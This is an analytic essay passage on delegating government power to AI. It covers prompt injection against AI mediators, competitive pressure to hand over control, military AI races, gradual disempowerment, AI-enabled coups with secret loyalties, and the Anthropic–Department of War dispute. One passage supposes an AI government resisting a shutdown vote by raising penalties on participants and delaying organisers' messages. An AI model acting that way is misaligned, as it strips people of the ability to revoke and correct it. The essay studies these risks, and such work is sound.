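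Mediation works best when people disagree because they misunderstand each other or haven't noticed an option they would all accept. Participants in a workshop reported in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* concluded that it can do less when people want opposing things. They discussed Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses AI to consult the public. The party takes no position on divisive issues, puts them to a direct vote, and acts only if there is consensus. A government can't always wait for consensus. If two towns each want 7 million of a 10 million saving, for example, no wording will satisfy them both.

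Participants may also try to manipulate an AI mediator. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British deliberation to study prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in an ordinary contribution. For example, a comment about a bypass could include an instruction to ignore everyone who opposes it. He found that the danger depended on how opinions were divided and how the attacker phrased the text. He also trained models to resist such attacks better. A human chair would not obey an instruction like this, so public consultations that use an AI mediator would have to guard against a new weakness.

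### What citizens might lose

A delegate has to ask its owner questions, and the questions can influence her answers. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if her delegate asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, and against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Opinion polls have the same problem, but a polling company doesn't vote on behalf of the people it interviews. Publishing the questions would let researchers check for bias, although this would be hard if every conversation were different.

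Delegates would also vary in quality, which would matter more in negotiations than in votes. Krier thinks this need not be a lasting problem, because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and the state could give people vouchers for a basic delegate. But the comparison with phones is too optimistic for negotiations, where a basic delegate would do worse against a better one, as a cheap lawyer does against a better lawyer. In a vote, each citizen would still have only one vote, however good their delegate was. It may therefore be safer to let delegates vote than bargain over people's rights.

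If most citizens used the same company's model, a software update could change millions of votes overnight. A tenant and her landlord might also have delegates from the same company, each of which was supposed to keep secrets from the other. Krier expects people to leave a bad provider quickly, but they can do so only if they notice the problem, and many owners of Habermolt agents never looked at what their agents had written. Using several independent models would help if they didn't share biases, but Qi and colleagues found that both of their models exaggerated the political differences between men and women.

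Low and Duys think the most fundamental objection is that much of the value of deliberation comes from taking part. People improve their views by arguing with each other, and might lose the ability to argue if delegates did it for them. John Stuart Mill had the same worry about the subjects of a good despot. Low and Duys reply that they want delegates to speak for people who would otherwise have no voice, such as a tenant who can't attend a meeting about her rent, not to replace people who already attend. It would be hard to keep delegates to that role, because people who used to attend may stay at home once delegates are available. A citizen who has stopped arguing about politics will also find it harder to notice when her delegate has misunderstood her.

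## Competitive pressure to hand over power, and whether it could be taken back

A country could deliberately give each citizen an AI delegate, but it could also end up with an AI-run government that nobody chose, through the many small decisions that Klein expects. Suppose a tax office lets software settle small disputes because people wait two years for a hearing. The planning department does the same after builders complain about delays, and the army hands some decisions to software because a neighbouring army already has.

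### Dean Ball's "silent consensus"

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI policy and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described how competition could lead people to hand power to AI. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. In it, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than rivals whose human staff use AI. People would only slow such a company down, so its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel".

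Other companies would then have to follow, whatever their managers thought about human control. If one firm's managers take two days to approve a contract and a rival's AI takes two minutes, the rival will win the customers. Ball thinks that if this happened throughout the world economy, people would lose their leading role in commerce, and markets might serve machines' demands as much as people's. He doesn't claim to know what would follow. Everybody might become rich, or a few people might hold nearly all the power, but he objects to people losing their leading role either way.

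In the lecture, Ball said many people in the AI industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This belief can help make itself true, because a firm that expects its rivals to remove their managers has a reason to do so first. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who thinks organisations with all sorts of goals end up "giving more of oneself to it", meaning to AI. This is only an insider's impression, but it fits Ball's account.

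The process may be slower than Ball's example suggests, because some steps in a job are harder to automate than others. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* cites Stanford research on these "weak links". If a permit goes through ten steps of a day each and AI makes nine of them instant, the permit still takes a day. But the person who does the remaining step now causes the whole delay, so there is more pressure to remove her. The same essay describes how AES, an American power company, cut an audit from fourteen days to one hour. If a manager took a day to sign off that audit, she would now account for almost all of the time it takes.

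Ball's argument is also stronger for human labour than for human ownership. Shareholders who check on a company once a year and can dismiss its board hardly slow it down, so competition gives the company little reason to remove them. They could still lose control in practice if they no longer understood what they were checking.

Ball's proposed remedies also have drawbacks. The Harvard Salient, in a critical review of the lecture, reports that he favours agreements between government and industry, backed by incentives, because he fears that direct regulation would drive dangerous development underground. He was also willing to consider restricting some information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objects that this would create a monopoly paid to behave well. It would also give a small group of people control of very powerful systems, which they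 might use against everybody else.

### Races between states

Most government departments face less competition than firms do, because citizens can't easily switch to another country's tax office. Armies are an exception. Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, are each deciding whether officers or AI systems will choose targets and order strikes. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

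In the first table, an army run by AI has a large advantage over one run by people:

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hands over** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A is better off by 1 if it hands over power, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore hand over power and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept people in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that stopped the three villages from building their flood barrier.

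In the second table, handing over alone is less attractive, perhaps because the AI might mistake a flock of birds for a missile and start a war:

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hands over** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to keep people in charge as long as B does too, but with these numbers it should hand over power if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. This is an assurance game, like the households' decision about whether to join a heating network.

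Countries need a different agreement in each game. In the assurance game, neither country wants to cheat, so inspectors only have to convince each side that the other is more likely than not to be keeping its promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by breaking the agreement even if it is certain that the other will keep it, so the agreement must include a penalty. If cheating gains a country 1 and the penalty is worth 4, inspectors need more than a 25% chance of catching a cheat for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

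No world court can enforce such a penalty against a large country, so each side usually threatens to hand over power too if the other does. If 3 and 1 are values per year, a country that cheated would then lose 2 a year. That is enough to deter cheating that inspectors discover quickly, but it would not deter a country that expected to win a war before anyone found out.

Which table is more realistic depends partly on how well aligned the leaders think their AI is. If they doubt that it will obey them, they expect to gain less from being first. Better alignment would make military AI less likely to start a war by mistake, but it could also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma by removing one of the leaders' reasons to wait.

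Verification would be difficult in both cases. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's countries destroy more than 2,600 missiles. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly running a huge weapons programme. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement provided no way to check whether they do.

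Human control is harder to inspect than a missile because an army could put an officer at every console and tell her to approve everything, or remove her with a software change soon after the inspectors left. Inspectors might learn more by watching military exercises and timing the responses, since no officer can assess a target in half a second. Governments would also need to know how much they had already automated. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants AI developers to tell governments how much of the developers' own work AI now does. Armies and ministries could report similar figures about themselves, though a rival would have to trust those figures.

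### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, without any AI system ever seizing power. They point out that institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whatever its ministers think of them. If AI did the work, the government would lose this reason. People could still vote, but they would depend more on their votes for protection.

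Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Companies that no longer needed workers might lobby for laws that favoured data centres over housing, and use AI-written media to make those laws popular. The voters who could have stopped this would have less money and worse information. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually become irreversible.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on workers for revenue. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and has remained one. But Norway needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army, so it is weaker evidence about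 a state that could do without them.

Most rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, which is a problem for the theory because pensioners neither work nor fight. Their votes seem to be enough to secure the spending. But pensioners also have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. An entire population that nobody needed to work or fight would have no such group to support it.

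*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that disempowerment may have begun long before AI, because civilisation may already have stopped organising itself around human flourishing. If this is right, AI is a smaller cause than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But people whose governments neglect them can still strike, resign or refuse orders, and AI could take away those options.

Good AI advisers might warn people in time, but a company that knew exactly where competition was leading would still lose customers if it alone kept its managers, just as A would still hand over in the prisoner's dilemma after reading the table.

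### Workers and soldiers who can refuse

A ruler needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow sent elite troops to prepare an assault on the Russian parliament building, but the troops refused to attack and the coup failed.

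AI could remove this source of popular power. If machines had run the railways and ministries in 1920, a strike would not have stopped them, and if machines had surrounded the parliament in 1991, they would have attacked unless somebody had built them to refuse. Elections depend on the same kind of power. A president who loses leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him if he stayed.

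Domestic surveillance shows how this could happen without a change in the law. In an interview with Persuasion before he joined OpenAI, Ball explained that a government can often buy data about its citizens legally, but that having analysts follow ordinary people's movements has been too expensive. AI agents could do the work of millions of analysts at almost no cost. They would also leave fewer people able to object to an order or tell a journalist about it.

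People's refusal to obey has never been a reliable protection. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government found others who would. Soldiers also carry out coups, so replacing them with machines would remove one common threat to democracy. Whether a country became safer would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

#### AI-enabled coups

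Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a few people could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Somebody who helps to build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which might pass to later systems if AI helps to build them.
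- A small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to the most capable systems. The last recommendation conflicts with Ball's idea of limiting some information to a trusted few. Sharing access makes a coup harder but gives more people a chance to misuse the system or let somebody steal it. A government could reduce this conflict by letting courts and opposition parties use and test a system without giving them copies of it.

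The report analyses a possible kind of coup that no one has yet carried out. Its main concern is systems that could replace most of the people a coup needs. Armies still consist mainly of people, which gives governments time to set rules.

#### Soldiers loyal to democracy

Scott Alexander's mildest proposal for handing over power is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. If they obeyed the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If they needed joint orders from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these few people could agree to rule as an oligarchy. Voters could approve each order with private digital keys, but Alexander thinks this is unlikely to happen. He accepts that his proposal is a form of handover, but sees it as a more final version of the trust that countries already place in human soldiers.

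Alexander calls the idea "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to protect the country's institutions. An AI army that was sincerely loyal to democracy could make the same mistake.

People often disagree about what democracy requires in the situations where soldiers matter most. In 2009 the president of Honduras tried to hold a vote on rewriting the constitution, and the courts ruled the vote illegal. The army arrested him and flew him to Costa Rica. His opponents said they were defending the constitution, while most foreign governments called his removal a coup. An army of AI soldiers would have had to either take a side or do nothing, and doing nothing would also have helped one side.

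A country could tell its AI soldiers to follow the highest court in such disputes. This would be clearer than telling them to protect democracy, but it would give great power to whoever appointed the judges. It might be safer to limit the soldiers to refusing orders in a few obvious cases, such as an order to arrest the legislature or cancel an election, and never let them remove a government themselves. Such soldiers would have refused to fly the president of Honduras abroad, but they could not have stopped a president who took power slowly through laws that looked legitimate.

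Somebody must also be able to correct the soldiers' mistakes, or any mistaken idea they had of democracy would last for ever. But an official who could retrain them alone would control the army, so a country could require a large majority in parliament, the courts and an independent technical body to approve any change. These people could conspire, as Alexander fears, but a conspiracy is harder when it needs hundreds of people from rival parties. Parliament would still depend on engineers to make only the change it had approved, so outsiders would need to test the soldiers before and after the change.

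### Anthropic and the Department of War

The American government has already fought with one of its AI suppliers over whether the company could refuse some military uses of its model. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the rules for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

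Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. War secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to name it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

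When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

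The two sides disagree about how large a role Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, a senior official, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make exceptions to either restriction. Some military decisions would then have needed the company's approval. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage rules. She also found that the company had no technical means to enforce those rules, see what the department typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model once the department was using it.

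#### Where the law stands

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, and she granted a permanent injunction. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

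The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The Washington majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

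The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force, so the department can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

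#### Who should have the last word

These cases concern what the department may do to a supplier that sets limits. Nobody in them disputes that it may buy its AI from somebody else. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Seventeen former security officials made a similar argument in October, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

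The ruling also complicates the advice in *AI-Enabled Coups* that developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup, because a department could treat a refusal as a defect that the supplier had put there. Permission for all lawful uses would not cover a coup, which is illegal, but somebody has to decide at the time whether an order is lawful.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That doesn't mean one department should set its own limits. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, OpenAI's deal with the defense department allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. The department can rewrite its own policy. Congress could instead pass limits on every supplier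 and agency, which no secretary or company could change alone.

The dispute is also a small test of how easily a government can stop using an AI system. In March 2026 Michael said on television that "we are dependent on this one provider". The president ordered agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but gave some, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Lin noted that the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, while it defended the ban in court. The government had other suppliers, and Claude was assisting officials who still governed. Removing a system that had replaced those officials would be much harder.

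### Acting together to end a delegation

Suppose a country's constitution lets parliament dismiss the AI that runs its ministries, and parliament votes to do so. If the AI does not give up power voluntarily, the vote has no effect until enough engineers, police and officials stop following its instructions and shut it down. Suppose also that each person who joins the shutdown gains 1 if enough others join but loses 2 if too few do, perhaps because the AI dismisses everyone who took part. Anyone who does not join gets 0 either way.

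A person who joins an attempt to shut down the AI gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. If she thinks the chance of success is p, her expected gain from joining is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is greater than two-thirds. So if everybody wants the AI gone but thinks the shutdown has a 60% chance of success, nobody will join and the AI will stay.

How confident people must be before they join an attempt to take back power depends on what they stand to lose. If each person would lose nine times as much from failure as they would gain from success, they will join only when they are more than 90% confident that enough others will too. If a union or a friendly government protects them, so that they would lose only half as much as they would gain, they need to be just over 33% confident. An AI could therefore keep power without persuading anybody that it deserved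 to, by increasing the penalties or making people less sure that others would join. If it ran the telephone network, for example, it could delay messages between the organisers. A well-aligned AI would do none of this and would step down when parliament asked, but people most need to be able to revoke an AI's power when they have misjudged its alignment.

The example also assumes that only those who join benefit, but a successful shutdown would benefit the whole country, so many people would prefer to let others take the risk. The strike against Kapp succeeded partly because unions and the legal government called for it publicly, so each worker knew that millions of others had heard the call.

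### Governing after the AI has gone

People who switched off an AI government would still need pensions, courts and clean water the next morning. Britain's departure from the European Union shows how hard it can be to take back delegated power even when nobody disputes the right to do so. The treaties let any member leave, and British voters chose to in June 2016. The EU had run Britain's trade policy since the 1970s, so the government had very few experienced trade negotiators. Britain left only in January 2020, and began physical checks on many food imports from the EU only in April 2024.

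Skills can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using it, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. If relying on AI did weaken the doctors' skills, officials who had relied on it for twenty years might struggle to run a benefits system themselves, and most of their successors would never have run one.

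A country could keep a realistic option of taking power back by giving the AI fixed terms, transferring power in stages, using several suppliers, and keeping people who can still do the work, though each of these measures has drawbacks.

**Fixed terms** end the AI's authority by default. If that authority expires after five years unless parliament renews it, the people who want to keep the AI have to organise, rather than its opponents. This works only if somebody outside the system controls the expiry, for example by holding the digital keys the AI needs to issue payments and orders. Fixed terms also create a regular risk of disruption and may discourage long projects. Renewal can also become a habit. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the American Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

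**Staged transfer** lets a country start with decisions such as parking permits and move to benefits, budgets and defence only if the earlier stages go well. At each stage it could hand the work back to people for a fortnight to check that it still could. The public would wait longer for any improvements the AI could bring, and some decisions would get worse during those fortnights. Good results with parking permits would also be weak evidence about defence, since a misaligned system has little to gain from cheating on permits. Each completed stage will leave fewer officials to object to the next.

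Using several suppliers would prevent any single company from exploiting a government's dependence on it. A country could have different companies' systems run different regions or ministries, each ready to take over from another. It would have to pay for spare capacity and make the systems compatible, and the models might still share a fault. But competition does little to protect citizens from their government. The Department of War was able to turn to other companies when Anthropic refused its terms, and a government that wanted to spy on its people could choose the supplier with the fewest restrictions.

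**Retained human skill** is probably the most expensive of the four. Suppose a benefits agency makes 2 million decisions a year, and people keep deciding 5% of them, chosen at random and without AI. If people get 8% wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, 6,000 more claimants a year will receive a wrong decision than if the AI decided every case. Letting claimants ask for an AI review would correct many of these mistakes while still giving officers practice. If each officer decides 1,000 cases a year, the agency would need 100 officers for this work but 2,000 to take over everything, so the 100 would have to be able to train the other 1,900 quickly.

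Competition makes all four harder to keep. A finance minister looking for savings could dismiss the 100 officers without making the service any worse that year. An army that held regular exercises without AI would spend time on skills that a rival had abandoned. Rival countries could therefore agree to hold such exercises in front of each other's inspectors. The inspectors would find it easier to watch officers run an operation with the AI switched off than to judge whether an officer at a console was making the decisions.
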